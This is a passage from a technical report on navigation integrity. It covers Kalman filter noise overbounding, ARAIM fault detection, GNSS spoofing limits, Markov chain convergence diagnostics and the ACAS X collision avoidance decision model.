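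This is because speed is calculated from differences between positions, and a nearly constant error cancels out of a difference. With a standard deviation of 1 m and an assumed τ of 100 s, the correlated error in the filter's model changes by about 14 cm from one second to the next. If the true τ is 50 s, the error changes by about 20 cm, so the speed estimate is noisier than the filter calculates.

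One way around the problem is to store every weight b and find the worst correlation pattern within stated limits. Langel, García Crespillo and Joerger estimate that with fast inertial sensors, such methods might run for only minutes before exceeding a computer's memory or speed.

### Bounding the noise spectrum

A better approach is to describe the noise by its power spectral density S(f), which shows how the variance is spread over frequencies. The area under S(f) is the variance. A slowly drifting error has most of its variance at low frequencies, while white noise has its variance spread equally over all frequencies.

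A linear filter multiplies the variance at each frequency by a factor |H(f)|² that depends on its gains. For example, the settled random-walk filter from the earlier sections, with a gain of 0.618, passes a constant sensor error in full. It passes only 20% of the variance of a sensor error that changes sign at every reading.

Let S be the true spectrum and S̄ the one the filter assumes. The actual and computed error variances are

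σ² = ∫ |H(f)|² S(f) df

σ̄² = ∫ |H(f)|² S̄(f) df

Because |H(f)|² is never negative, σ̄² is at least as large as σ² if S̄ is at least as large as S at every frequency. Gallon, Joerger and Pervan give this short proof in *High-Integrity Modeling of Nonstationary Noise Processes for GNSS/INS Integration* (2026), though Langel and others had derived the result earlier. They extend it to filters whose gains change with time, for which the factor becomes |H(f, t)|², and to any linear combination of state components. The variances contributed by independent noise sources add, so engineers can bound each source separately.

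Nishimura's result on overstated noise, described in the section on wrong models, applies to noise that is uncorrelated over time. The spectral result also covers correlated noise. It also explains the vehicle example. Changing the time constant from 50 to 100 seconds raises the spectrum at low frequencies but lowers it at higher ones, which heavily influence the speed estimate.

However, the theorem bounds only the variance, so multiplying by 5.33 still requires the filter's error to be Gaussian. Trilles and colleagues call extending spectral bounds to non-Gaussian errors a key remaining step. Engineers can thus prove bounds for independent non-Gaussian errors, or for Gaussian errors with uncertain correlation, but real satellite errors often are non-Gaussian and also have uncertain correlation.

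### Gauss–Markov bounds

A filter can represent a Gauss–Markov error with one extra state component, so engineers like to use such a process as the bounding model. Its spectrum is

S(ω) = 2σ²τ / (1 + ω²τ²)

where σ² is the variance and ω is 2π times the frequency. At low frequencies this is close to 2σ²τ, which is largest for the longest time constant. At high frequencies it is close to 2σ²/(τω²), which is largest for the shortest. No single value of τ between the two limits covers both ends unless the variance also increases.

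Langel, García Crespillo and Joerger built on a result by Tupysev and colleagues that uses the longest time constant and multiplies the variance by τ_max/τ_min. García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel (2020), in *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure*, found the smallest multiplier k that works for a stationary Gauss–Markov model. Let τ̂ be the time constant of the bounding model. Covering the low frequencies requires kτ̂ ≥ τ_max, and covering the high ones requires k/τ̂ ≥ 1/τ_min. Multiplying the two conditions gives k² ≥ τ_max/τ_min, so the best choice is

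k = √(τ_max/τ_min) and τ̂ = √(τ_min τ_max)

They also proved that this spectrum is at least as high as any possible true spectrum at every frequency in between. The table compares the bounds for a true variance of 1 m² and a time constant between 10 and 100 seconds.

| Noise model | Variance | Time constant | Low-frequency level, 2σ²τ | High-frequency level, 2σ²/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible true time constant | 1 m² | 10 s | 20 | 0.20 |
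| Longest possible true time constant | 1 m² | 100 s | 200 | 0.02 |
| Earlier bound | 10 m² | 100 s | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| Tightest stationary bound | 3.16 m² | 31.6 s | 200 | 0.20 |

The earlier bound is ten times too high at low frequencies, which matter most to a filter that averages over a long time, but it can be the better choice just after the filter starts. Langel, García Crespillo and Joerger proved that the extra state's variance can start at only 2σ²/(1 + τ_min/τ_max), or 1.82 m² here, and grow from there. In the vehicle example, this lower starting variance gave a tighter position bound than the newer stationary model for the first 300 seconds. García Crespillo and colleagues then found a similar reduction in the starting variance for their own model.

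The same three researchers applied the earlier bound to a more realistic problem in *Overbounding GNSS/INS Integration with Uncertain GNSS Gauss-Markov Error Parameters*. Their filter combined GPS with a navigation-grade inertial unit during a simulated approach that began at 7,000 feet and included a turn banked at 25 degrees. It needed five extra state components per satellite, so with ten satellites it would have 66 state components. The time constant of the error from reflected signals could be anywhere from 10 to 900 seconds, so the earlier bound multiplied that error's variance by 90, while the newer bound would multiply it by 9.5.

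When the true time constants were in the middle of their ranges, the filter's computed standard deviation was up to 70 cm larger than the actual one. At a multiplier of 5.33, that adds up to 3.7 m to the protection level, which is acceptable on an approach with a 35 m limit. But the simulation calculated its straight-line approximations around the aircraft's true path, which isn't available to a real filter. It also assumed that the parameters of the inertial errors were known exactly.

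### Noise that changes over time

The spectral theorem assumes stationary noise, meaning noise whose statistics don't change over time. Gallon and colleagues extended the method to two kinds of nonstationary noise.

The error left in satellite ranges after correcting for tropospheric delay changes slowly. Researchers examined this error using data from 100 ground stations throughout 2018. At one Russian station, its variance was clearly larger between late April and late September. They divided each station's record into periods with roughly constant statistics, calculated a spectrum for each period, and chose a model whose spectrum lay above all of them. The model was a Gauss–Markov process with a standard deviation of 9 cm and a time constant of 20 hours.

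The method needs periods at least ten times as long as the correlation time, so a time constant of 20 hours requires more than eight days. The proof also assumes that the noise statistics are constant over the past measurements that still affect the filter, so it is less reliable for a filter with a very long memory.

The other kind is flicker noise in inertial sensors. Its spectrum rises so steeply towards zero frequency that its total variance is unbounded. Gallon and colleagues estimated this spectrum from five recordings of a small inertial unit kept still at constant temperature. The manufacturer's specification matched the average of the five spectra but did not lie above all of them, so a filter designed from it could underestimate its error. Each recording lasted about ten hours and therefore contained little information about drifts slower than that.

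Gallon and colleagues state three limits to the extension. They assume that linearisation errors are small and leave them out of the bound, although the previous section described filters in which those errors were severe. They also assume that the recorded spectra include the worst conditions expected in service, so a year with more extreme weather than 2018 could invalidate the model. Finally, they exclude rapid changes, which they recommend treating as faults. For example, when Hurricane Lane reached Hawaii in August 2018, the average tropospheric error at one station jumped from −5 cm to +5 cm, stayed there during the storm, and then fell back.

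### Solution separation

An overbound describes the errors of a satellite that is working normally. A broken satellite clock can produce a range error of any size, so such faults need a different method. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, relies on the receiver usually tracking more satellites than it needs. Airliners have used RAIM for horizontal guidance since the mid-1990s. The newer Advanced RAIM uses two frequencies and up to four satellite constellations, and the working group aims to use it for vertical guidance as well.

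Advanced RAIM commonly uses solution separation. The receiver computes one position from all its satellites and a further position for each suspected fault, leaving out the satellites that the fault would affect. If satellite 3 is faulty, the position without satellite 3 is still good. The error of the full solution can be split in two:

full error = (full solution − subset solution) + subset error

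The receiver can measure the difference between the full solution and the subset solution, and it raises an alert if that difference exceeds a threshold. Without an alert, the full solution's error is at most the threshold plus the subset solution's error. This holds however large the fault is, because the faulty satellite has no effect on the subset solution.

Suppose a receiver sees ten satellites. The full solution has a vertical standard deviation of 2 m, and each solution that omits one satellite has a vertical standard deviation of 3 m. For ordinary weighted least squares, the difference between the full solution and any one of the others has a variance of 9 − 4 = 5 m², or a standard deviation of 2.24 m. A threshold of five standard deviations is 11.2 m, which noise alone would exceed in about one comparison in 1.7 million.

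The total integrity risk is a sum over the possible faults:

P(hazard) = Σ P(hazard | fault k) × P(fault k)

One term of the sum covers the case of no fault. If each of ten satellites has a fault probability of 10⁻⁵ per approach, the combined fault probability is 10⁻⁴. The chance of a hazard given a fault must then be at most 1 in 1,000 to keep the risk from faults at 10⁻⁷. A Gaussian subset error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 3.29 standard deviations, or 9.9 m. The protection level is therefore 11.2 m + 9.9 m, or about 21 m. It would be 10.7 m if faults were ignored.

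The fault probability is an input to this calculation, and the receiver cannot check it. If satellites fail ten times as often as assumed, the risk at 21 m can also be ten times the permitted risk. A more cautious calculation using the higher rate would have raised the protection level by only 1.8 m.

*Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) calculates the fault probability as the fault rate multiplied by the sum of the exposure time and the average fault duration. The duration is included because a fault may begin before the flight operation and continue into it. If faults occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and last an hour on average, the probability of a fault during a one-hour operation is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

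The number of possible fault combinations doubles with each additional satellite, so the receiver doesn't check them all. The working group's algorithm adds combinations to the list to be checked until the total probability of those left out is below 8 × 10⁻⁸. In the example, there are 45 possible pairs of faulty satellites, with a total probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the receiver can leave them out. Langel, García Crespillo and Joerger used a probability of 10⁻⁴ for a fault affecting a whole constellation in their main simulations. That is a thousand times the permitted risk, so the receiver also needs a position calculated without that constellation.

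After an alert, the receiver can exclude the suspect satellite and continue navigating. Joerger and Pervan, in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, show that this reduces the risk of losing guidance but raises the integrity risk, partly because the receiver may exclude the wrong satellite.

A Kalman filter needs a bank of sub-filters, each of which omits its suspect satellite for the whole period that the sub-filter covers. Removing a satellite only from the latest update would leave its earlier errors in the estimate.

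Langel, García Crespillo and Joerger simulated this for ten minutes of GPS and Galileo measurements, with one satellite missing from each 24-satellite constellation. They calculated the share of the world where LPV-200 guidance would be available at least 99.5% of the time. That share rose from 84.6% with single-moment fixes to 97.8% with filtering, even though they had inflated the noise model to keep the error bound rigorous when the time constants were uncertain. With known time constants, it would have reached 99.5%.

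### Risk over a whole approach

The multiplier of 5.33 gives a probability of 10⁻⁷ at one moment, but the requirement applies to a whole approach, which lasts about 150 seconds. A position error that is safe at one moment may become dangerous a minute later.

The current standard for satellite receivers assumes that errors are perfectly correlated over 360 seconds, so the whole approach counts as one sample. *A simple and robust K-factor computation method for GNSS integrity needs* (Mimouni, Maliet and Antic) points out that this is the most optimistic assumption for Gaussian errors. A 6-second time to alert divides the approach into 25 intervals, and if their errors were independent, the risk would be nearly 25 times what was intended.

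A theorem from the 1960s implies that independent errors are the worst case, so a multiplier of 5.88 keeps the risk over 25 moments below 10⁻⁷ however the Gaussian errors are correlated. That is only 10% larger than the 5.33 needed for a single moment, because Gaussian tails fall so steeply. In the opening example, the largest permitted standard deviation drops from 6.6 m to 5.9 m.

Assuming that errors are independent is therefore dangerous inside a filter, because real errors are correlated and average out more slowly than independent ones. Over an approach, the same assumption is cautious because it counts more separate chances for the error to exceed the limit.

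Mimouni and colleagues also tested a method that derives the multiplier from a bound on the spectrum of the position error. For a pure Gauss–Markov error with a time constant of 360 seconds, the multiplier was 5.80. When white noise made up just 5% of the variance, it rose to 9.86, because a Gauss–Markov spectrum has to be much larger to cover white noise at high frequencies. A spectral bound can therefore be far too loose to use even when it is rigorous.

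### Spoofing

Spoofing is the deliberate transmission of false satellite signals. Since 2023, airline crews flying near conflict zones have reported false GPS signals that caused errors in their receivers and the connected inertial systems. The calculations above do not cover spoofing, because their fault lists contain only failures of satellites and constellations.

Solution separation detects faults by comparing the positions computed from different subsets of satellites. If a spoofer imitates only two of ten satellites, these positions will probably differ and the receiver will raise an alert. But if the spoofer imitates all ten consistently, every subset gives the same false position, so the differences stay small and the receiver computes a normal protection level around that position.

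An inertial system provides an independent check, but a slow attack can go undetected. García Crespillo and colleagues list a typical accelerometer bias of 20 millionths of gravity for a navigation-grade unit. Suppose false signals make the aircraft's height appear to accelerate away from the truth at that rate. After ten minutes the height is wrong by 35 m, which equals the alert limit. The filter can adjust its estimate of accelerometer bias to match the discrepancy, so the innovations remain small. If the signals then stop and the aircraft continues on inertial data alone, the wrong bias and velocity estimates increase the error to 141 m after another ten minutes. A barometric altimeter could reveal the error, unless the filter also treats the altimeter's disagreement as a bias.

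In principle, engineers could add spoofing to the fault list. The matching sub-filter would have to exclude all satellite signals, starting from a time before the attack began, and rely on inertial data and any other sensors. If the accelerometer bias were uncertain by 20 millionths of gravity, that alone would bring the standard deviation of the sub-filter's vertical error to 35 m after ten minutes. Even if the prior probability of spoofing were only 10⁻⁵, the protection level would have to be at least 90 m, and the approach would be unavailable.

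The prior probability is also much harder to justify than a satellite failure rate. Attackers choose where and when to transmit, so an average over all flights is a poor estimate of the risk on a route near a war. If an attack that the receiver could not detect pushed the error past the alert limit on one in 1,000 approaches to a particular airport, the integrity risk there would be 10⁻³, ten thousand times the permitted level. Yan and colleagues warn that a correctly performed integrity calculation can still have little connection to the real operation if it omits a relevant fault.

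## When has a Markov chain converged, and can anyone tell?

Engineers can calculate how many steps a Markov chain needs to converge if they know its transition probabilities and it has few enough states. If they can only watch it run, they often can't be sure it has converged, because a stuck chain can produce the same output as a converged one. Mathematicians can prove upper bounds on the convergence time of some complicated chains, but these may be a hundred or even ten thousand times too high. Bounds that loose are tolerable in a calculation done before an aircraft enters service, but not in one that must finish before the next radar scan.

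### The mixing time of a known chain

A transition matrix P lists the probability of moving from each state to any other, or of staying in the same state, in one step. Suppose the navigation sensor from the first section still degrades with probability 0.01 per hour but now recovers with probability only 0.02. If "healthy" is the first state and "degraded" the second, the rows of P are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.02, 0.98). Multiplying the current probabilities by P gives those for the next hour. A distribution π is stationary if this multiplication leaves it unchanged, so π = πP. Here π assigns probability 2/3 to healthy and 1/3 to degraded.

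By the convergence theorem, the distribution of a finite chain approaches the same stationary distribution from every starting state if the chain is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means the chain can get from any state to any other. Aperiodic means the numbers of steps in which it can return to a state are not all multiples of some number greater than one. A chain that switches between two states at every step fails the second condition, because its position always depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

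The usual measure of closeness is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the sensor starts out healthy, the distance from π after t hours is

(1/3) × 0.97ᵗ

This first falls below 0.01 after 116 hours. If the sensor starts out degraded, the 1/3 becomes 2/3 and it takes 138 hours.

The factor 0.97 is an eigenvalue of P, a number by which each step multiplies some pattern of deviation from π. Every transition matrix also has the eigenvalue 1, which belongs to π itself. The spectral gap γ is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues, or 0.03 here. By convention, the mixing time t_mix is the number of steps that brings the distance down to 1/4 from the worst starting state. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a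 single sample path*, give the standard bounds:

(1/γ − 1) ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ (1/γ) ln(4/π_min)

Here π_min is the smallest stationary probability of any state. The bounds apply to reversible chains, which in the long run make each transition as often as its opposite. Every two-state chain that can move both ways is reversible. The sensor's true mixing time is 33 hours, between the bounds of 22 and 83. Because the upper bound contains a logarithm, a huge number of states doesn't by itself make a chain slow. A chain with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely states and the same gap as the sensor's would still mix within 2,400 steps.

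If both switching probabilities are one in a million, the stationary distribution is half healthy and half degraded, and the chain needs about two million steps to come within 0.01 of it. But a run of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of never leaving its first state. If each step is an hour, an operator could collect 10,000 hours of steady data from a healthy sensor and see no sign that it will be degraded half the time in the long run.

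### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Bayes' rule divides by p(y), which in a complicated model means adding up the probabilities of every possible explanation of the data. Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, the method Bergman used to match radar echoes to aircraft, avoids this sum by running a chain whose stationary distribution is the posterior. The fraction of steps the chain spends in each state is an estimate of that state's probability. (Whether the posterior itself matches reality is a separate question for a later section.)

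The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is the best-known way to build such a chain. In its simplest form, it proposes a random move and accepts it with probability

min(1, p(new) p(y | new) / [p(old) p(y | old)])

Suppose a radar receives two echoes from two aircraft flying close together, and the prior times the likelihood is 0.006 for one pairing of echoes with aircraft and 0.003 for the other. If the algorithm always proposes a swap, it accepts every move to the first pairing and half of the moves to the second. In the long run, the chain therefore spends two thirds of its steps in the first pairing, which is that pairing's correct posterior probability. The algorithm doesn't have to compute p(y), because it cancels out of the acceptance ratio.

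If the algorithm instead reassigns one echo at a time, it must first assign both echoes to the same aircraft to switch from one pairing to the other. If that assignment is a million times less probable, the chain switches pairings only about once in two million steps. The stationary distribution is almost unchanged, but the chain now behaves like the sensor that appeared never to change.

Users normally discard the early part of a run, called the burn-in. The remaining steps are still correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent samples. For the first sensor chain, with its gap of 0.03, 10,000 steps determine the long-run fraction about as precisely as 152 independent samples would. That number is the effective sample size.

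### Drift and minorisation

If the state is continuous, or there are too many states to list, engineers usually can't calculate the eigenvalues. *The Coupling/Minorization/Drift Approach to Markov Chain Convergence Rates* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains the main alternative, a coupling argument. It uses two copies of the chain, one at the chosen starting point and one already in the stationary distribution. Their random moves are coordinated so that the copies tend to meet, and after meeting they move together. The chain's total-variation distance from the stationary distribution after n steps is then at most the probability that the copies haven't yet met.

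The proof needs two conditions. The drift condition uses a function V that is large for states far from the centre. The average value of V after one step from x must be at most aV(x) + b, with a below 1, so the copies keep returning to the region where V ≤ d. The minorisation condition requires the next-step distributions from all states in that region to share a common part with total probability at least ε, so whenever both copies are in the region, they merge on the next step with probability at least ε.

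Jones and Hobert (2004), in *Sufficient burn-in for Gibbs samplers for a hierarchical random effects model*, state the bound that Rosenthal derived from these conditions in 1995. If d > 2b/(1 − a), then for any r between 0 and 1,

distance after n steps ≤ (1 − ε)^(rn) + (Uʳ/A^(1−r))ⁿ [1 + b/(1 − a) + V(x₀)]

where x₀ is the starting state, A = (1 + d)/(1 + 2b + ad) and U = 1 + 2(ad + b). The first term covers copies that have had at least rn chances to merge and missed them all. The second covers copies that have had fewer chances.

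Jones and Hobert applied the bound to a Gibbs sampler, a form of MCMC that redraws some of the unknowns while holding the others fixed. Their model had several groups of measurements with unknown group averages and unknown variances, like readings from several altimeters that each have their own bias. For a simulated set of five groups of ten measurements, the bound guaranteed a distance below 0.01 after 3,415 steps when the prior mean equalled the data average of −0.93, but only after 794 million steps when the prior mean was 0.

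Jones and Hobert think it unlikely that the chain itself slowed down so much. In a related problem, the same theorem guaranteed convergence after 335 steps, while simulations by van Dyk and Meng suggested that 2 were enough. The bound also depends on how easy the algorithm is to analyse. For another data set, the guarantee was 16,631 steps for a sampler that redraws the averages together, and 4.8 × 10¹⁹ for one that redraws them separately. At the speed Jones and Hobert report, 1.5 minutes per million steps, 4.8 × 10¹⁹ steps would take about 140 million years.

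Qin and Hobert (2020), in *On the limitations of single-step drift and minorization in Markov chain convergence*, measured exactly how loose a drift-and-minorisation bound is for a chain whose convergence rate they knew. The chain consists of ten independent Gauss–Markov errors, each of which keeps half its value from one step to the next. In the long run, the distance to the stationary distribution halves with each step, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 7 steps. A standard drift-and-minorisation calculation gave a factor of 0.99993 per step instead of 0.5, which corresponds to about 66,000 steps.

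They then proved that no choice of V and region could bring this type of bound below 0.922, or about 57 steps. The region must contain a good share of the stationary probability, and the next-step distributions from any two of its points must overlap. In many dimensions, typical points are too far apart for both to hold. As the dimension grows, the true factor stays at 0.5 while the best possible bound approaches 1. Using the transition probabilities over several steps can fix this, but usually nobody can write those down for a realistic MCMC algorithm.

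Sharper results exist for some algorithms. In *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, Brown (2026) studied algorithms that draw every proposal from one fixed distribution. In high dimensions, the logarithm of the required number of steps is close to the relative entropy between the posterior and the proposal distribution, a measure of how much they differ. If both are Gaussian with independent components and the proposal has twice the posterior's standard deviation in each component, this gives roughly 120 steps for 15 components and 8 million for 50.

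### R-hat and other diagnostics

In most applications, as Hobert and Jones (2001), in *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, observe, users don't look for an exact answer on burn-in. They run convergence diagnostics on the output instead. The most popular is R-hat, which compares several chains started from different points. For long runs, the traditional version is approximately

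R-hat ≈ √(1 + B/W)

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If the chains agree, R-hat is close to 1. A common rule accepts values below 1.01, which allows the averages to differ with a standard deviation of up to 14% of the spread within a chain.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, showed that the traditional R-hat misses failures when a chain has heavy tails or the chains have different variances. For example, two chains centred on zero would pass even if one had three times the spread of the other. Their replacement uses the ranks of the values and catches both problems.

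No version of R-hat can detect an error that all the chains share. Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran four chains on a distribution with two well-separated, equally probable peaks, starting all four in the same peak. After 20,000 steps each, the chains had missed half of the distribution. Over 30 repetitions, R-hat never exceeded 1.0023 and the effective sample size never fell below 4,858, far above the usual minimum of a few hundred.

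Starting the chains in different places helps only if someone knows where the peaks are. Suppose that in Brown's algorithm a region holds half of the posterior probability but only one proposal in a million lands there. If four chains start from random proposals and run for 10,000 steps each, there is a 96% chance that none of them visits the region. Brown proves that inaccurate runs of this algorithm can pass R-hat and similar diagnostics.

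Adding more diagnostics doesn't solve the problem. Matsui Smola proves that for any finite list of diagnostics that compare averages, there is a chain with the correct stationary distribution that passes all of them at every finite time without having converged. This is possible because a finite number of averages doesn't determine a distribution. For example, a standard Gaussian has the same mean, variance and skewness as a fair coin toss scored +1 or −1. If the chain's remaining error is known to be smooth in a certain technical sense, each well-chosen diagnostic tightens a bound on that error. But the user has to justify assuming smoothness, and the chain's output may not contain the evidence.

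### The computational hardness of detecting convergence

A diagnostic could examine the program that generates the chain as well as the chain's output. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, asked whether any such diagnostic could be both reliable and fast. The diagnostic's input is a circuit that computes the next state from the current state and some random bits. A small circuit can describe an enormous chain, since 100 bits can label 2¹⁰⁰ states.

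The task is deliberately easy. The diagnostic must accept if the chain is within 1/4 − δ of its stationary distribution by step t, and reject if it is still more than 1/4 + δ away at a later step ct. Either answer is allowed in between. The diagnostic also receives a correct upper bound, t_max, on the mixing time, and may run in time polynomial in t_max and the size of the circuit.

The problem remains hard in three versions:

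- From one given starting state, it is at least as hard as every problem in SZK, the class of problems whose answers a prover can demonstrate while revealing essentially nothing else.
- From the worst starting state, it is coNP-hard, so a fast diagnostic would imply that P = NP.
- With no useful limit on the mixing time, it is PSPACE-complete, which means as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

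The first result covers large approximation errors. If t_max is 1,000 times t and δ is 1/8, c can be as large as 71, so it is hard even to distinguish a chain that has mixed by step t from one that is still unmixed at step 71t. The difficulty comes from the worst starting state. For example, a chain might mix quickly except from states that solve a certain logic puzzle, where it stays for a long time. Anyone who could tell whether this chain mixes quickly from every state could also tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

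These results depend on unproved assumptions. The coNP result assumes that P and NP differ, and the PSPACE result makes the weaker assumption that P and PSPACE differ. The SZK result makes a stronger assumption, which Bhatnagar and colleagues describe as the general belief, that some problems in SZK have no polynomial-time solution. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not overturn any of these assumptions, because the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time.

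Worst-case hardness of this kind rules out a fast diagnostic that works for every chain, but engineers may still be able to prove that their particular chain mixes quickly.

### Estimating the mixing time from one path

Suppose the transition probabilities are unknown, but we have one long recorded path of a chain with a known, finite list of states. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from such a path alone. The procedure counts the observed transitions, estimates the transition matrix and its eigenvalues, and allows for the error in each estimate.

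The interval is informative only after the path has visited every state often enough. The 10,000-step run that never left its first state puts the probability of leaving below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. It gives no information about the probability of returning, so the spectral gap could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

Hsu and colleagues proved that for any estimator and any path of at most 1/(4π_min) steps, where π_min is the long-run probability of the rarest state, there is a two-state chain with a spectral gap of at least 1/2 for which the estimated gap is wrong by 1/8 or more with probability at least 3/8. If the rarest state is a fault with a long-run probability of 10⁻⁷, that path length is 2.5 million steps. At one step per flight hour, an operator would need more than 2.5 million hours of data to estimate even a fast-mixing chain's gap reliably.

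*Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) extended the theory to non-reversible chains. This matters for health monitoring because an engine goes from new to worn to overhauled, and not in the reverse order. For such chains the ordinary spectral gap predicts the mixing time poorly, so the paper estimates a "pseudo-spectral gap", which compares several steps of the chain with the same steps in reverse.

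The table gives path lengths for estimating the relevant gap to within 10% (relative error η = 0.1), for a chain with d = 100 equally likely states and a gap of 0.01. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only the scale.

| Kind of chain | Length proved sufficient | Length some chains require |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 1/(π_min γ η²) = 10⁶ | d/(γη²) = 10⁶ |
| Non-reversible | 1/(π_min γ³ η²) = 10¹⁰ | d/(γη²) = 10⁶ |

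For reversible chains, the two lengths match. The 2015 procedure would have needed 10¹⁰ steps. The 2017 version needs fewer because it first samples the chain only every few steps, which makes a small gap easier to measure. At one step per hour, a million steps take 114 years, although a fleet can collect them sooner if its aircraft all follow the same chain. Simulated chains don't have this problem, but a realistic MCMC chain has far too many states to visit.

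### Before service and in flight

A designer who uses a Markov chain before the system enters service has time to deal with these difficulties. If the chain has only a few thousand states, standard linear algebra gives the spectral gap directly. A guaranteed burn-in of 794 million steps takes 20 hours at Jones and Hobert's speed, which is acceptable for a calculation done once. If the bound is 10¹⁹ steps, the designer can choose a different algorithm.

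Suppose instead that an onboard tracker has one second to process each radar scan. At the same speed it completes about 11,000 steps, enough for a guarantee that requires 3,415 steps but not for one that requires 794 million. Even a processor a thousand times faster would need 71 seconds to run 794 million steps. The two guarantees came from the same measurements and differed only in the prior mean. In flight, the measurements arrive after the software is finished, so the designer needs a bound that covers every set of measurements that could occur. In Jones and Hobert's example, the bound was by far the worst when the data disagreed with the prior. For a tracker, that could happen when another aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly.

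Running the chains until R-hat falls below 1.01 doesn't solve this, because they may all be stuck in the same region, or R-hat may still be too high when the one-second limit is reached.

Rare events require many more steps. A total-variation distance of 0.01 allows the probability of any event to be wrong by up to 0.01, which is 100,000 times an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷. The first sensor chain can converge much more closely than that with little extra computation, since it reaches a distance of 0.01 in 116 steps and falls below 10⁻⁸ in 569. But to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁷ to within 10%, MCMC needs the same billion independent samples as a particle filter, or about 66 billion steps if its samples are as correlated as the sensor chain's.

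For these reasons, timing is much easier to guarantee for onboard software that performs a fixed number of operations, such as a Kalman filter update or a lookup in a table computed before service.

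## What can be proved about decisions that rest on an estimated Markov model?

Engineers can prove that a decision is the best one for an estimated Markov model, and they can calculate the probability of failure under that model very accurately. Extending either result to real aircraft requires a bound on the model's errors, and the general bounds are far too loose for events as rare as collisions. The best-documented example is ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Researchers have examined it with probability calculations, geometric proofs, simulations and flight tests. They found faults that the designers could fix and showed that it improved on the previous system, but they did not prove a collision rate.

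### Two models of an encounter

Airliners have carried the previous system, TCAS, since the 1990s. It projects the paths of both aircraft as straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. ACAS X replaces most of those rules with a table of numbers. Both systems try to prevent near mid-air collisions, meaning that two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision below 10%.

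The developers used two Markov models. The first, an encounter model, generates realistic encounters for testing. For the US version, researchers took nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, picked out the occasions when aircraft came close to each other, and fitted two Bayesian networks to them. A Bayesian network gives the probability of each variable given the few others it depends on, so it can represent, for example, that higher aircraft tend to fly faster. One network generates the starting positions and speeds. The other generates the values at each time step from those at the step before, which makes the simulated encounter a Markov chain.

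EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, fitted a similar model to over 12 million flight hours of radar data. Its analysts removed the effect of TCAS advisories from the tracks wherever the data recorded them, so that the model would not represent successful avoidance as normal flight.

The second model is much simpler, and the designers use it to calculate the advisories. For vertical advisories, its state contains only the relative altitude, the two climb rates, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. Using that time to represent all the horizontal motion keeps the table small enough to compute.

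### Solving the decision problem

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on an action taken at each step, with penalties for actions and outcomes. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) rebuilt an early published version of the ACAS X process. In this model, the intruder's climb rate changes every second by a random Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 180 ft/min. After a first climb or descend advisory, the pilot has a 1/6 probability of starting to comply in each second. A near collision has a large penalty, while alerts, reversals and stronger advisories have smaller ones.

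Dynamic programming solves the process backwards from the moment the aircraft meet. Let J_t(s, a) be the expected total cost of giving advisory a in state s with t seconds left. Then

J_t(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) min J_{t−1}(s′, a′)

where c is the immediate cost, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the next advisory a′. The costs with no time left are known, so the computer can fill in the table for one second, then two, and so on up to 40.

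Suppose a near collision has a cost of 10,000 and an alert has a cost of 10. If an alert would cut the probability of a near collision from 0.0005 to 0.0001, the expected cost is 11 with the alert and 5 without it, so the best action is to stay silent. If it would cut the probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the expected cost is 20 with the alert and 100 without it, so the best action is to alert.

Sometimes the best action is to wait. Suppose an intruder at the same altitude is about to either climb or descend, with equal probability. A climb advisory now leads to a near collision with probability 0.01 if the intruder also climbs, and never if it descends, so its expected cost is 10 + 50 = 60. If waiting a second reveals the intruder's direction, and an advisory to go the other way then leaves a risk of only 0.001, the expected cost of waiting is 20. The real table shows this behaviour for intruders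 at nearly the same altitude.

The table assumes that the state is known. In flight, the tracker supplies several possible states with weights, and ACAS X uses these to average the table's costs and choose the advisory with the lowest average. Suppose the intruder is above with probability 70% and below with probability 30%. If descending has a cost of 12 when the intruder is above and 60 when it is below, its average cost is 26.4. Climbing, with the costs reversed, averages 45.6. If giving no advisory has a cost of 30 either way, the system advises a descent. At 50–50, both manoeuvres would average 36, so the system would give no advisory.

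This method, called QMDP, is exact only if all uncertainty disappears after the next second. Otherwise, the calculated cost is too low. The weights come from the tracker's filter, so an overconfident filter can make a doubtful advisory look like a clear choice.

### Optimal for the model, safe in the air

Dynamic programming finds the rule with the lowest expected cost in the discretised model. That cost combines collisions with nuisance alerts, so a lower cost need not mean fewer collisions. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou recalculated the table on finer grids with the original costs, near collisions became significantly more likely, but the expected cost still fell because there were fewer alerts.

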